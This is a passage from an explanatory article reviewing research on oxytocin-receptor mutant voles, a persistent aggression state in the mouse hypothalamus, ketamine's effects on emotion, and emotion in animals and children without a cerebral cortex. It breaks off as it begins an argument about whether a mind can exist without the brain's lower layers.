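Gene editing avoids that problem. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred three lines of voles, each with a different mutation in the oxytocin receptor gene. One mutation added a single letter of DNA, another deleted two short stretches, and the third deleted a long one. A radioactive substance that normally binds to the receptor did not bind anywhere in the mutants' brains. The researchers also bred each line with ordinary voles for several generations to remove any accidental mutations elsewhere in the genome.

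Each mutant lived for a week with a normal vole of the opposite sex before taking the partner-preference test. In all three lines, males and females huddled more with their partners than with strangers, much as normal voles did. Most groups also attacked strangers more than partners, although the difference was not significant in the males of one line. The researchers used two enclosure designs and kept the animals at three universities, so a quirk of one laboratory is unlikely to explain the result.

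The mutants were also attentive parents. The researchers watched voles from two of the lines in four 20-minute sessions over the first days after their pups were born. Mutant mothers and fathers spent as much time as normal parents huddling over, licking and grooming their pups. Mice without the receptor leave their pups scattered around the cage, but the researchers never saw this in the mutant voles.

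Nursing was harder for the mutant voles. Oxytocin makes the breast release milk, and the pups of mice without the receptor all die within about a day. Many of the mutant voles' pups survived to weaning, but the litters were smaller and the pups lighter. Six mothers, all mutants, dropped out of the observations because they or their partners had died. Berendzen and colleagues suspect complications of pregnancy, birth or nursing. The receptor therefore mattered more for the physical work of motherhood than for the affection people usually associate with oxytocin.

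### Slower bonds and friendlier meetings with strangers

Normal voles come to prefer a partner in less than a week, females after only six hours together and males after about five days. In *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers tested one of the mutant lines after these shorter periods. Neither the males nor the females without the receptor preferred their partners. Their preference was normal after a full day together for females, or seven days for males, so the missing receptor had delayed the bond but not prevented it.

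One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the mutants might be less sensitive to the smells, sounds or contact that start bonding, and so need more of them, rather than being slower at bonding itself. The partner-preference test cannot distinguish these possibilities, since either would delay the preference.

Once bonded, mutants of both sexes were friendlier than normal bonded voles towards an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex when their partner was absent. The "promiscuity" in the paper's title refers to this friendly contact, which the researchers scored separately from mating. When the partner was present, the mutants still chose the partner. Preferring one animal and rejecting others therefore seem to be partly separate processes, and the receptor matters more for rejection. The groups were small, and the journal's editors called the evidence solid but asked for larger samples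 and more thorough tests of behaviour.

Sharma and colleagues also measured gene activity in the nucleus accumbens before and after voles had paired. In normal voles, one group of genes rose and fell in activity together, and this activity was linked to whether the animal had paired. This pattern was largely missing in voles without the receptor, even though they came to prefer their partners. So two voles may show the same preference while their brains differ in ways that normally go with bonding. These differences may not matter for behaviour, but they make it less likely that something else had fully replaced the receptor in the mutants.

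Friendship seems to suffer more than pair bonding. Prairie voles also form attachments to particular companions of the same sex, and *Oxytocin receptor absence reduces selectivity in peer relationships*, a 2025 study led by Annaliese Beery, tested these attachments in voles from the same mutant line. The mutants took longer to form friendships and lost them quickly in a large enclosure shared with other voles. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships*, when normal and mutant voles could press a lever to reach another animal, the mutants pressed about as often for a stranger as for their companion. Beery concludes that oxytocin is needed for relationships with particular individuals but not for sociability in general, though her team also found that the mutants got less reward from company of any kind.

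### Compensation, related receptors or a helping role

Compensation during development is the obvious way to reconcile the drug studies with the mutants. In The Transmitter's *'Mind-blowing' study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin*, Larry Young, who carried out some of the early oxytocin studies, compared the mutants to a street band that has learned to play without a conductor. He said an orchestra that has always had a conductor may struggle without one. Nirao Shah, one of the leaders of the 2023 study, replied that early orchestras had no conductors and that oxytocin might be one player among many.

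Young's view has a good precedent in zebrafish. Berendzen and Manoli describe cases in which fish develop severe blood vessel defects if researchers reduce a gene's activity, but not if the gene is missing from the start, because other genes then become more active. In the voles, though, nobody has identified what compensates for the missing gene. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in the production of oxytocin or vasopressin. When Beery's team electrically stimulated the nucleus accumbens of mutants, it released less oxytocin than usual, which rules out the simplest form of compensation, more oxytocin. They took these measurements in brain tissue, so release might differ when voles meet.

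Even a small amount of oxytocin could act on vasopressin receptors. Berendzen and colleagues saw no difference in one of these, V1a, in the few mutants they checked, but V1a might already share some of the oxytocin receptor's function in normal voles, so it would not have to become more common to substitute for it. This would be redundancy rather than compensation, and it would help explain why a drug that affected both receptors could harm bonding more than the loss of one. The researchers propose testing voles that lack V1a, or both receptors.

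Another possibility is that the oxytocin receptor helps a bond form but was never essential. This fits the delay that Sharma and colleagues found, as well as earlier experiments in which blocking the receptor with a drug for just the first few hours of living together delayed the preference for a partner, and adding receptors made it appear sooner. But it doesn't explain an experiment cited by Johnson and colleagues, in which males given a blocking drug in the nucleus accumbens throughout a long period together still failed to prefer their partners. If the receptor only speeds up bonding, these males should have caught up, as the mutants did. Either the mutants had compensated for the missing receptor or the drug had affected something else.

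More activity at the receptor does not always mean more attachment. Johnson and colleagues gave male voles LIT-001, a drug that enters the brain easily and activates the oxytocin receptor with few effects on related ones. Males that received it before four hours with a female formed a stronger preference for her. In a separate experiment, males received injections after the four hours, just before the test. The eight that received an inactive injection preferred their partners, but the nine that received the drug showed no clear preference. Johnson and colleagues suggest that activity at the receptor normally signals that a partner is present, so a vole that already has the signal has less reason to seek her out. With so few animals, this explanation is only a possibility, but the result fits badly with the idea that more oxytocin simply produces more love.

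The most useful experiment would remove the receptor from adult voles that had developed with it, then let them live with a mate for a week or more. If they never bonded, the best explanation for bonding in the mutants would be that they had compensated for the missing receptor during development. If they bonded late, it would seem more likely that the receptor helps voles bond but isn't essential. Until this experiment is done, it remains uncertain how much a normal adult vole relies on the receptor.

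The constitutive question is easier to answer. The mutant voles became attached, at least by the usual behavioural test, without oxytocin acting on its own receptor, so that action is not part of what attachment is. This holds even if something else compensated for the missing receptor. But the substitute may have been another peptide, so the voles do not show that attachment can exist without peptides.

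### Aggression that outlasts its cause

Peptides may contribute something more general to emotion than a liking for one's mate. A reflex such as a blink ends almost as soon as its cause does, but an angry animal stays ready to fight after its opponent has gone. Many researchers treat this persistence as a mark of emotion. Other marks include scalability (the state can be weaker or stronger) and generalisation (a state with one cause affects how the animal responds to other things).

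David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology has searched the mouse hypothalamus for what makes aggression persist. Male mice attack unfamiliar males that enter their cage, and a group of neurons in the lower, outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus helps control these attacks. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, published in 2023, reports that about 20 per cent of these neurons gradually became more active during an encounter and stayed active. In a mathematical model of the whole group, one pattern of activity rose as the mouse became more aggressive and faded only slowly. *The neural computation of internal affective states* (Nair, 2025), a thesis that brings together the laboratory's work, reports that the rate of fading also predicted how aggressive different mice were.

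This arrangement is called a line attractor, and it works like a marble in a long, level gutter. If the marble is pushed along the gutter, it stays in its new place, but if it is pushed up the side, it rolls back down. The marble's position represents the combined activity of many neurons. Its position along the gutter corresponds to the strength of the aggressive state, so the same neurons can hold a mild state or an intense one. In an approximate line attractor, the gutter slopes slightly, so the marble slowly drifts back to the start.

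A slow pattern like this could reflect signals from elsewhere, such as the continued sight of an opponent. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* by controlling the neurons directly. They held each mouse's head still under a microscope while it watched other mice fight, which activates many of the same neurons as fighting. They could then identify neurons that contributed to the slow pattern and activate five at a time with precisely aimed pulses of light. Each pulse raised the slow pattern of activity further, and the rise persisted after the light went off. When they activated five neurons that contributed to a faster pattern, the activity soon died away. Activating randomly chosen neurons did not produce a lasting rise either.

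The hypothalamus can therefore hold and add up brief inputs when the mouse is not fighting. But a mouse with its head fixed cannot attack, so the experiment does not show that the added activity made the mice more aggressive. The brain might hold such a signal without the mouse being angry in any ordinary sense.

### How a brief input can last

A simple equation describes movement along the gutter:

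*dx/dt = −x/T + input*

Here *x* is the strength of the state, *dx/dt* is how fast it is changing, and *T* is a time constant in seconds. The input raises *x*, and the term −*x/T* pulls it back towards zero. A larger *T* weakens this pull, so the state fades more slowly. Once the input stops, the fraction of the original state left after *t* seconds is *e* to the power −*t/T*, where *e* is about 2.718.

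Suppose an intruder appears for a moment and raises *x* to 1. Five seconds later, almost nothing remains if *T* is 0.1 seconds, but about 95 per cent remains if *T* is 100 seconds. The time constant also determines whether the effects of repeated provocations build up. The last column of the table gives the strength of the state just after the last of three brief inputs of 1, spaced five seconds apart.

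| Time constant *T* | Left after 5 seconds | Strength after third input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Almost nothing | 1.00 |
| 10 seconds | 61 per cent | 1.97 |
| 100 seconds | 95 per cent | 2.86 |

With the shortest time constant, the third provocation has no more effect than the first, but with the longest it leaves the animal almost three times as aroused. So persistence and escalation, which look like separate features of anger, can both come from a long time constant.

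The activity of a single neuron usually fades in a fraction of a second, so something must make the group's activity last much longer. One candidate is connections that let the neurons keep exciting one another. If each neuron's own activity fades with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, and excitation from the others replaces 99.9 per cent of what is lost, the group's time constant is 0.1 divided by 0.001, or 100 seconds. The connections must be very precise, because replacing only 99 per cent reduces the time constant to 10 seconds. The other candidate is a neuromodulator whose effects on a cell are slow. A brain could also use both, with the neuromodulator making the circuit less dependent on exact connections.

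### Removing peptide receptors in adult mice

In 2024, the laboratory tested whether peptides played such a part. Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues describe the experiment in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*. They edited the genes of adult mice to disrupt the receptors for both oxytocin and vasopressin, but only in the hypothalamic neurons that control aggression, and recorded those neurons while the mice met intruders. The mice attacked less, the neurons' activity was less persistent, and the line attractor disappeared from the researchers' model of that activity.

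However, the neurons' overall activity fell only slightly, and they still responded differently to male and female intruders, and to different behaviours, almost as well as before. Losing the receptors had mainly shortened *T* in the equation. The peptides seem to affect how long the response lasts more than what the neurons respond to. Nair's thesis supports this, since oxytocin and vasopressin produced lasting responses in the same type of neuron in isolated brain tissue.

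This is strong evidence that lasting activity in these neurons depends on peptide receptors, but weaker evidence that the mice attacked less because that activity was lost. Losing the receptors might have reduced aggression in some other way. It would help to restore the lasting activity with light in mice without the receptors and see whether they attacked more. Because the researchers removed both kinds of receptor together, the main result can't be used to tell how much each contributes.

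Adult mice need these receptors, while voles bred without one do not. The voles may have had time to compensate, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Mountoufaris and colleagues removed two receptors and studied aggression towards an intruder, while the vole researchers removed one and studied pair bonding. The two species may also use the same peptides differently. The mouse results are therefore consistent with both compensation and redundancy in voles.

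Nothing in this experiment suggests that the peptides had to act as hormones. Ovarian hormones may affect persistence on a much longer timescale. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024) describes a similar pattern in the hypothalamus of female mice, linked to how receptive they are to mating. It lasts through pauses in mating and seems to track increasing sexual arousal, but it appears only during the fertile part of the female's cycle. Nair suggests that hormones alter the circuit over days. If so, a hormone could determine whether a state can last, even if something else sustains it from moment to moment. But many things change during the natural cycle, so an experiment that replaced one hormone at a time would be more convincing.

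Peptides can shorten a state as well as prolong it. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, a study of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that neuropeptide signalling reduces how long worms keep fleeing after a shock.

The equation contains no peptides. It would be the same if the time constant came from connections between neurons or from an electronic circuit, so it gives no reason to think that a state needs a particular chemistry to persist. But it also leaves out most of what makes a state an emotion. The quantity *x* could stand for fear, sexual arousal or the temperature of hot tea in a cool room, which falls in roughly the way the equation describes. In the mouse, *x* stands for aggression because it links intruders to attacks. The equation also doesn't show whether the state feels like anything. Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025), in *The neural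 computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, say only that such states may contribute to emotional feelings in humans.

A state may not need to last long to count as an emotion. The men with lower back injuries who told Hohmann that their fear ended sooner than before still called it fear. How quickly fear fades could help distinguish a fright from a lasting dread without being what makes either of them fear.

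### A puff of air and a dose of ketamine

Mice cannot say whether a lasting pattern of brain activity goes with a lasting feeling. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) therefore gave people and mice the same mildly unpleasant stimulus, a puff of air to the eye from a device that opticians use to measure eye pressure. People received up to 40 puffs, in groups of eight, with a few seconds between puffs.

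Both species blinked immediately and then kept their eyes partly closed for longer. The researchers treated the blink as a reflex and the longer closure as a sign of emotion. Several observations support this. People called the puffs unpleasant, and one said "it made me jump!" In mice, the longer closure built up over a series of eight puffs and faded gradually afterwards. The mice were also temporarily less interested in a reward, so the puffs affected more than their eyes.

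The researchers then used ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from themselves and their surroundings at lower doses. At these doses, both species still blinked when the air hit the eye, but the longer closure shrank. People knew the puffs were happening but mostly stopped finding them unpleasant. Phencyclidine, a related drug, had the same effect on mice. The sedative diazepam and the opioid buprenorphine did not separate the two responses, so ketamine did more than make the animals sleepy.

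Kauvar and colleagues recorded brain activity from patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of severe epilepsy, and from thousands of individual neurons in mice. Each puff very quickly triggered activity across much of the brain. Activity then continued for longer in some regions, especially in the frontal cortex and parts of the thalamus in mice. Ketamine left the fast response largely intact but shortened the lasting one in both species. In the mice, one pattern of activity rose further with each puff in a series and took tens of seconds to fade after the last. With ketamine, each puff still produced a brief rise, but the rises no longer built up.

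The team reproduced this with a model much like the equation for aggression, with one time constant for the fast response and another for the lasting one. They needed to change only the second to imitate the effect of ketamine. Versions in which the drug weakened the input or slowed its spread across the brain fitted the data less well. On this account, ketamine blunts the emotion by making the lasting response fade too quickly to accumulate, though the person still notices every puff.

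The human evidence is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The first group had only four volunteers, all of whom had taken ketamine before and could probably tell when they had received it. Among the patients with electrodes, 14 received the puffs and a comparable dose of ketamine, but the researchers analysed the brain activity of only the seven whose longer eye closure became significantly smaller on ketamine and recovered afterwards. This selection was reasonable, because some patients were taking an epilepsy drug that can weaken ketamine's effects and others hardly closed their eyes to begin with. But it prevents any estimate from these patients of how reliably ketamine reduces the response, and the brain changes may be typical only of people in whom it does.

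Ketamine also changes much more than how long brain activity lasts. It produced unusual slow rhythms in the brain and weakened the coordination between regions, and people felt dissociated. Any of these effects could have made the puffs less unpleasant. The lasting activity also isn't specific to emotion. Mice had a shorter version of it after a neutral tone, and ketamine shortened that too. The drug may disrupt the brain's general ability to sustain a signal, which emotion, memory and many other functions need.

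Ketamine blocks a receptor for glutamate, a fast neurotransmitter, rather than a receptor for oxytocin or vasopressin. Kauvar and colleagues suspect that the lasting activity normally depends on brain regions keeping one another active. If they are right, a mouse may stay angry partly because of slow peptides, but stay upset after a puff of air mainly because of fast signals between brain regions.

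## Children and animals without a cerebral cortex

Some animals and children live with little or no cerebral cortex. Their behaviour shows how much of an emotion the rest of the brain can produce, though it is much harder to tell whether they feel anything. Most theorists have long assumed that conscious experience arises in the cortex, which makes up about three-quarters of the human brain's mass, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* The ketamine experiment might also suggest that a mouse needs its cortex to be upset, because when puffs of air upset the mice, much of the lasting activity was in the frontal cortex.

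### Play and rage after decortication

Rats cope well with decortication, the surgical removal of the cortex. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews experiments on rats that lost the cortex as newborns or as adults. Once they had recovered, a casual observer would have noticed nothing wrong with them in an ordinary cage. They groomed, climbed, swam, ate, played and defended themselves. Both sexes could mate with normal partners, and females that had lost the cortex as newborns could raise pups. Cats that had the operation in infancy found their way around by sight and touch, and could use a visual cue to choose the correct arm of a maze.

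The animals did lose some abilities. Parts of the rats' mating behaviour were missing or abnormal, the mothers' care was deficient in some respects, and some skilled movements disappeared. An experienced observer could pick these rats out by their posture and movement. But they did as well as normal rats on several learning tests. Besides the brainstem, the operation leaves the basal ganglia, large clusters of cells deep in the forebrain that contribute to some of the surviving behaviour.

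Play is perhaps the most surprising behaviour to remain after the cortex is lost, because it requires an animal to respond to a partner from moment to moment. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) reports that play and the other basic emotional urges remain when an animal loses its cortex early in life. Some emotional responses become stronger, possibly because the cortex normally restrains them.

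Physiologists used the term "sham rage" for displays of anger that they assumed involved no feeling. The Swiss physiologist Walter Hess applied it to cats that attacked when he electrically stimulated the hypothalamus. According to Panksepp, Hess privately believed that the cats were truly angry. Hess later explained that he had called the rage "sham" so that behaviourists, who thought science should study only observable behaviour, would not dismiss his work. His use of the term was therefore not based on evidence that the cats felt nothing.

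### Merker's visit to Disney World

Children with hydranencephaly are born without most of the cerebral hemispheres. One cause is a stroke before birth. The body reabsorbs the damaged tissue, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. Some cortex usually survives, often at the back of the brain and along the midline, but it may have lost its connections or not work at all. A newborn with the condition can seem healthy, and doctors sometimes discover it only when the baby fails to develop as expected. Most of the children later have severe difficulty moving, and many have seizures.

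In 1994 a medical task force gave hydranencephaly as an example of the vegetative state, in which a person wakes and sleeps but is unaware of anything. Merker thinks doctors reached this view by assuming that consciousness requires a cortex. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues examined four of the children at home and judged all four conscious by the usual clinical standards.

Merker joined an internet group for the children's parents and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and filmed four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old. They smiled and laughed when they seemed pleased, and cried or arched their backs when they didn't. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children preferred a particular toy or tune, and a few kicked hanging trinkets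 to make a noise or pressed a switch to start a toy.

Merker argues that the surviving cortex probably doesn't explain this behaviour. Some of the cortex that processes sight often survives, but the cortex that processes sound rarely does. If the children relied on what was left, they should see better than they hear, but most of them hear well and see poorly. The brainstem's hearing pathways are usually intact, while the optic nerve shares a blood supply with the lost tissue and is often damaged.

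This argument is good for hearing but weaker for emotion, because the surviving tissue sometimes includes cortex near the front of the midline, which could contribute to laughter or distress. Better evidence comes from a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled, although an examination after her death found no brain tissue above the thalamus, and even her thalamus had not worked. Her case makes it very likely that the brainstem can produce a human smile, but it doesn't show what she felt.

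Merker proposes that the upper brainstem selects the next action, which requires combining information about where things are, which actions are possible and what the body needs. He suggests that a need becomes conscious when it matters to that choice. Breathing, for example, is automatic until the gases in the blood reach dangerous levels. The person may then have to clear their airway or escape from a pit full of carbon dioxide, and they feel a panicky sense of suffocation. On this theory, the cortex greatly enriches what a person is conscious of, but a simple feeling can occur without it.

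Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, which seems to contradict Merker. He answers that such damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex. A child whose brainstem developed without those signals might not be affected in the same way. The voles bred without an oxytocin receptor may have adapted similarly. If Merker is right, these children cannot show what an ordinary adult's subcortex could do alone.

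He finds some support in the work of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who treated epilepsy in adults by removing large areas of cortex while the patients were awake under local anaesthetic. They kept talking to him as he cut. Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper reported from 750 operations that even the loss of a whole hemisphere did not end consciousness. The operations show that a person can lose any of several large areas and stay conscious, but all these patients kept a great deal of cortex, so consciousness may still require some.

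### What caregivers reported

Because a week with five families is too little to support a claim about a whole condition, Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, surveyed 108 caregivers of children with hydranencephaly. They recruited the caregivers in 2006 and 2007 through online groups with about 200 member families. Of the survey's 408 questions, 106 had some bearing on whether the child was conscious, and about 90 people answered a typical one.

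| Question about the child | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% |
| Can hear? | 93% |
| Knows the caregiver and immediate family? | 91% |
| Smiles? | 89% |
| Shows fear or dislike? | 67% |
| Gets angry or has tantrums? | 41% |
| Can see? | 31% |
| Gives hugs or kisses? | 26% |
| Uses any words meaningfully? | 14% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt? | 9% |

A further 39 per cent said the child could see sometimes. When asked about the child's general mood, 58 of 98 caregivers chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", and two could not tell.

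Aleman and Merker respond to the concern that parents might see more in their child than is there by noting that most of them passed up easy chances to exaggerate. For example, 91 per cent said they had never seen their child touch a sore place, though a parent who wanted to exaggerate could surely have remembered one occasion. The caregivers also said sight was the weaker sense, which fits the usual pattern of damage to the brain and optic nerves.

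These answers suggest that the caregivers were honest and observant about what the children did, but they are weaker evidence of what the children felt. Of the 85 caregivers who explained how their child showed pain, 70 mentioned crying or something like it, but the dispute is over whether a child without a cortex can cry without feeling pain. The survey also had no comparison group or independent observers. The caregivers were volunteers from a support group that Aleman had founded, and 29 of the children had died before the survey, so some answers relied on memory. The researchers also did not know how much cortex each child had.

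Aleman and Merker find further evidence in the children's seizures. Sixty per cent of caregivers said that the child sometimes drifted into a blank, unresponsive state, as people with absence epilepsy do, and most found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker argue that consciousness must have returned, since the child was awake throughout. But the caregivers could see only that the child had stopped responding and then started again, so a sceptic can still doubt that there was any experience to interrupt.

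The survey suggests that not all of these children are in a vegetative state as doctors usually define it. Many of them react differently to familiar and unfamiliar voices, so they do more than wake and sleep. They seem to have at least simple emotions, whether or not they feel them.

### Roger and the missing insula

Unlike these children, the patient known as Roger can describe what he feels. At 28, he survived a viral infection that destroyed several regions often linked to emotion. They included the amygdala on both sides, about 90 per cent of the insula, and nearly all of the anterior cingulate, a strip of cortex near the front of the midline that is active during pain. He has severe amnesia and cannot smell or taste, but his intelligence is normal. In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) gave him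 a long series of tests and found that he can still recognise himself, tell his own actions from other people's and reflect on his own mind.

Some neuroscientists had proposed that all emotional awareness depends on the insula, the region mice needed in order to become more cautious when their hearts were paced to race. If so, Roger should have felt little or nothing. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested this on four separate days by putting his hand in warm water for comparison and then in water at 0 °C. A curtain hid the hand, and nobody told him whether to expect warm or cold water. He moved a slider to rate either how strong or how unpleasant the pain was.

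In warm water, Roger reported almost no pain and kept his hand in for the full three minutes. In cold water, he rated his pain at the maximum in three trials and at 8.7 out of 10 in the fourth. He shouted, his heart sped up, and his face showed about as much pain as other men's do. On average, he pulled his hand out after 87 seconds, while 29 healthy men lasted 185 seconds. The healthy men were 29 years old on average and Roger was 55, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests he felt at least as much pain as they did. The missing regions may normally help to restrain pain.

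Roger's case shows that a person can suffer without nearly all of the regions that many scientists had thought essential to suffering. But much of his cortex is intact, including the main areas that receive touch from both sides of the body, so his case does not show that a person can suffer without a cortex. He had also lived with the damage for more than 25 years, and Feinstein and colleagues think his brain may have reorganised itself to preserve pain because it is so useful. They tried to find out which regions were active when he was in pain, but could not because he moved too much in the scanner.

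Even researchers who attribute feelings to the subcortex accept this limit. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* quotes an interview with a patient whose insula had been destroyed on both sides by the same kind of infection. When asked to imagine that their mind was someone else's, the patient asked when the brain transplant had taken place. The paper concludes that the case refutes only the theory about the insula, and relies on animals without a cortex for the wider claim. In *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, Damasio, Damasio and Tranel suggest that the subcortex provides basic feelings and the cortex mostly connects them to decisions and imagination.

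### Damage and stimulation below the cortex

People can lose consciousness when certain parts of the brainstem are damaged, though they did not lose it after Penfield's much larger operations. The South African neuropsychologist Mark Solms told Scientific American that "the lights go out" after such damage. In the 1940s Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun discovered that stimulating certain groups of brainstem cells activated the whole cortex. Damage in the same places could leave animals drowsy or comatose.

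This shows that consciousness depends causally on the brainstem, which both sides accept. It leaves open whether the brainstem produces feelings itself or only keeps the cortex awake so that the cortex can produce them.

Coma is a poor way to test whether the brainstem contributes directly to feelings or only keeps the cortex active, because a comatose animal loses wakefulness along with any signs of feeling. Philippi and colleagues point out that the brainstem regions some researchers connect with basic feelings are not the ones that control wakefulness. One region linked to feelings is the periaqueductal gray, which surrounds a narrow channel of fluid in the midbrain. Damage confined to it is a better test, provided that the animal stays awake. If the animal no longer showed fear, anger or interest in anything, the region would seem to do more than keep the cortex active. But the region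 also helps to organise the movements of attack and escape, so the animal might have lost only the ability to show what it felt.

Stimulating the region gives more direct evidence, because people can describe what they feel. Panksepp reports that stimulating the periaqueductal gray causes intense feelings that fade quickly when the current stops. In animals, stimulating the midbrain and nearby regions produces whole, natural-looking behaviour, such as exploration or defence. Merker notes that stimulation further forward or further back tends to produce only fragments of such behaviour.

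Panksepp argues that animals care about electrical stimulation of the brain, so a cat that hisses when stimulated may be angry rather than just showing a reflex. Animals learn to switch the current on at some sites and to escape or avoid it at others. Weaker currents are enough to produce these effects in the lower regions of the brain, and he knows of no good evidence that stimulating specific parts of the neocortex, which makes up most of a mammal's cortex, is strongly rewarding or punishing. If the cortex produced the feeling from signals it received from lower regions, he argues, stimulating the cortex should cause pleasure or distress more easily.

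This is good evidence that the subcortex does more than control the muscles of an angry face. It produces states that change what the animal later seeks and avoids. Whether those states are also felt depends on whether something can reward or punish an animal without being felt. Panksepp thinks this unlikely, because rewards and punishments in people usually come with feelings. But the people who described their feelings had a cortex, and the current may have affected it indirectly. A low threshold in the midbrain could also mean that the midbrain is the easiest place to start a process that ends in the cortex.

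### The dispute over where feeling arises

Panksepp, Merker and Solms hold that the subcortex can generate feeling by itself. Panksepp includes this in a larger theory in which learning and thought build on a primitive emotional level. Solms, who has also spent time with children with hydranencephaly, says the evidence that they feel is the same as the evidence that a dog or cat does. He thinks feelings evolved to help animals decide which of several competing needs, such as food, sleep and safety, to attend to first.

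Matthias Michel, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, believes that dogs and cats are conscious, both because of how they behave and because they have a cortex like ours. He thinks birds are probably conscious too, since they have a structure with a similar function. He doubts that fish are, because in his view even seeing a dim light "would require something like the cortex."

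His main evidence comes from vision. Signals from the eye pass through the subcortex to the visual cortex and sweep quickly through higher areas, apparently without awareness. People report seeing something only later, when areas of the cortex send signals back and forth. Damage to the visual cortex can cause blindsight, in which people respond to things they insist they can't see. Freeman, Odegaard and colleagues (2025), in *Transcranial Focused Ultrasound for Identifying the Neural Substrate of Conscious Perception*, describe a patient, G.Y., who answered 75 per cent of the questions in a visual task correctly. When invited to bet on his answers, he did not bet more often on the right ones, so he seemed not to know when he was right. A child with hydranencephaly might similarly smile at a familiar voice without any experience of hearing it or being pleased.

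Blindsight is only a loose comparison for these children, though it shows that complex responses can occur without awareness. People with blindsight do much better when they have to guess than when they have to say whether anything was there. Two-thirds of the caregivers said that the child could call attention to himself or herself, and many described shouts or cries when the child was alone or hungry. That looks more like wanting something than like a forced guess. People with blindsight also still have most of their cortex, so they show only that the subcortex can guide behaviour without producing conscious sight in that brain, not that it never produces experience of any kind.

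Solms objects to starting with vision. Everyone agrees that a brain can process an image unconsciously, but he argues that a feeling is conscious by nature, so no feeling can be unfelt. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show whether a particular child has feelings, because the child might have an emotion without feeling it.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux makes a similar distinction for fear. In the "two systems" model that he and Daniel Pine proposed in 2016, the amygdala belongs to a circuit that detects threats and organises defence unconsciously, while the conscious feeling of fear depends on cortical circuits. A rival theory holds that activity in the amygdala is enough to produce the feeling. The panic of S.M. and the twins, whose amygdalas were destroyed, shows that fear does not always need the amygdala, as LeDoux would expect. But it doesn't show that the fear came from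 the cortex, since the brainstem could also have produced it.

### Tests with focused ultrasound

Until recently, researchers could stimulate deep parts of the human brain precisely only by putting electrodes into it. Focused ultrasound can reach them through the skull. A device outside the head directs sound waves at a target, where the changing pressure alters the activity of nerve cells. At best, the spot is about as wide as one wavelength:

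*wavelength = speed of sound ÷ frequency*

Sound travels through tissue at about 1,500 metres a second, so a frequency of 500,000 cycles a second gives a spot about 3 millimetres wide. In practice, the skull distorts the beam, and the affected area can be tens of millimetres long. Researchers also cannot yet reliably predict whether a given pattern of pulses will excite or suppress the cells.

Michel proposed these experiments in a paper with Daniel Freeman, a neurophysiologist who takes the opposite view of where consciousness arises. Electrical stimulation of the amygdala can cause fear, anger or joy, and one of the experiments would test where those feelings arise. A volunteer would do something that engages the amygdala, such as judging the emotion in a face, while ultrasound suppressed one of the regions that receive its signals. If suppressing part of the cortex removed the feeling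 of fear but left the racing heart and the urge to escape, the result would favour LeDoux. If the feeling survived the suppression of every cortical region suspected of producing it, his position would be much weaker.

Michel has also described a result that would change his mind. He told Scientific American that he "would be blown away" if stimulating the subcortex restored the sensation of pain to a person who had lost it through damage to the cortex. The strength of that evidence would depend heavily on how much cortex the person still had. Roger felt pain without several cortical regions, but someone who thinks pain depends on the cortex can argue that other cortical regions had taken over.

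Ultrasound is likely to be better at showing which parts of the cortex matter than at showing whether any cortex is necessary. Volunteers have to describe what they feel, and language depends on the cortex. If ultrasound could switch off a volunteer's whole cortex for a minute, the volunteer would be unable to answer questions during that time and might remember nothing of it afterwards. Both theories predict that the volunteer would report nothing, so the result would not distinguish between them.

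Researchers have already used the method on the thalamus of healthy people, as in *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025). Freeman and colleagues describe results in which one pattern of pulses made people more sensitive in a perceptual task and another made them more cautious in their judgements. According to Nautilus' *The search for where consciousness lives in the brain*, some of the next experiments by Freeman's group will stimulate the visual cortex and areas in the frontal cortex. These experiments may reveal a lot about sight, but if Solms is right, sight is a poor guide to how the brain produces a feeling such as fear.

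## Whether removing the lower layers of the brain would remove the mind

Panksepp, Merker and Solms hold that the subcortex can produce feelings without the cortex. Some people go further and say that the cortex could do nothing mental without the subcortex. On this view, thought and language rest on primitive layers of fear, hunger and desire, and would vanish if those layers did. A machine without such layers could then never have a mind, however clever it seemed. The argument has four steps:

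1. Higher functions, such as thought and language, arose from lower ones, such as hunger and fear.
2. The higher functions still depend on the lower ones.
3. Without the lower layers of the brain, therefore, there would be no mind.
4. So nothing built without those layers can have a mind.

Scientists who study the brain have mostly been concerned with the first three steps. The fourth comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI).

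### Jackson's levels and Panksepp's nested processes

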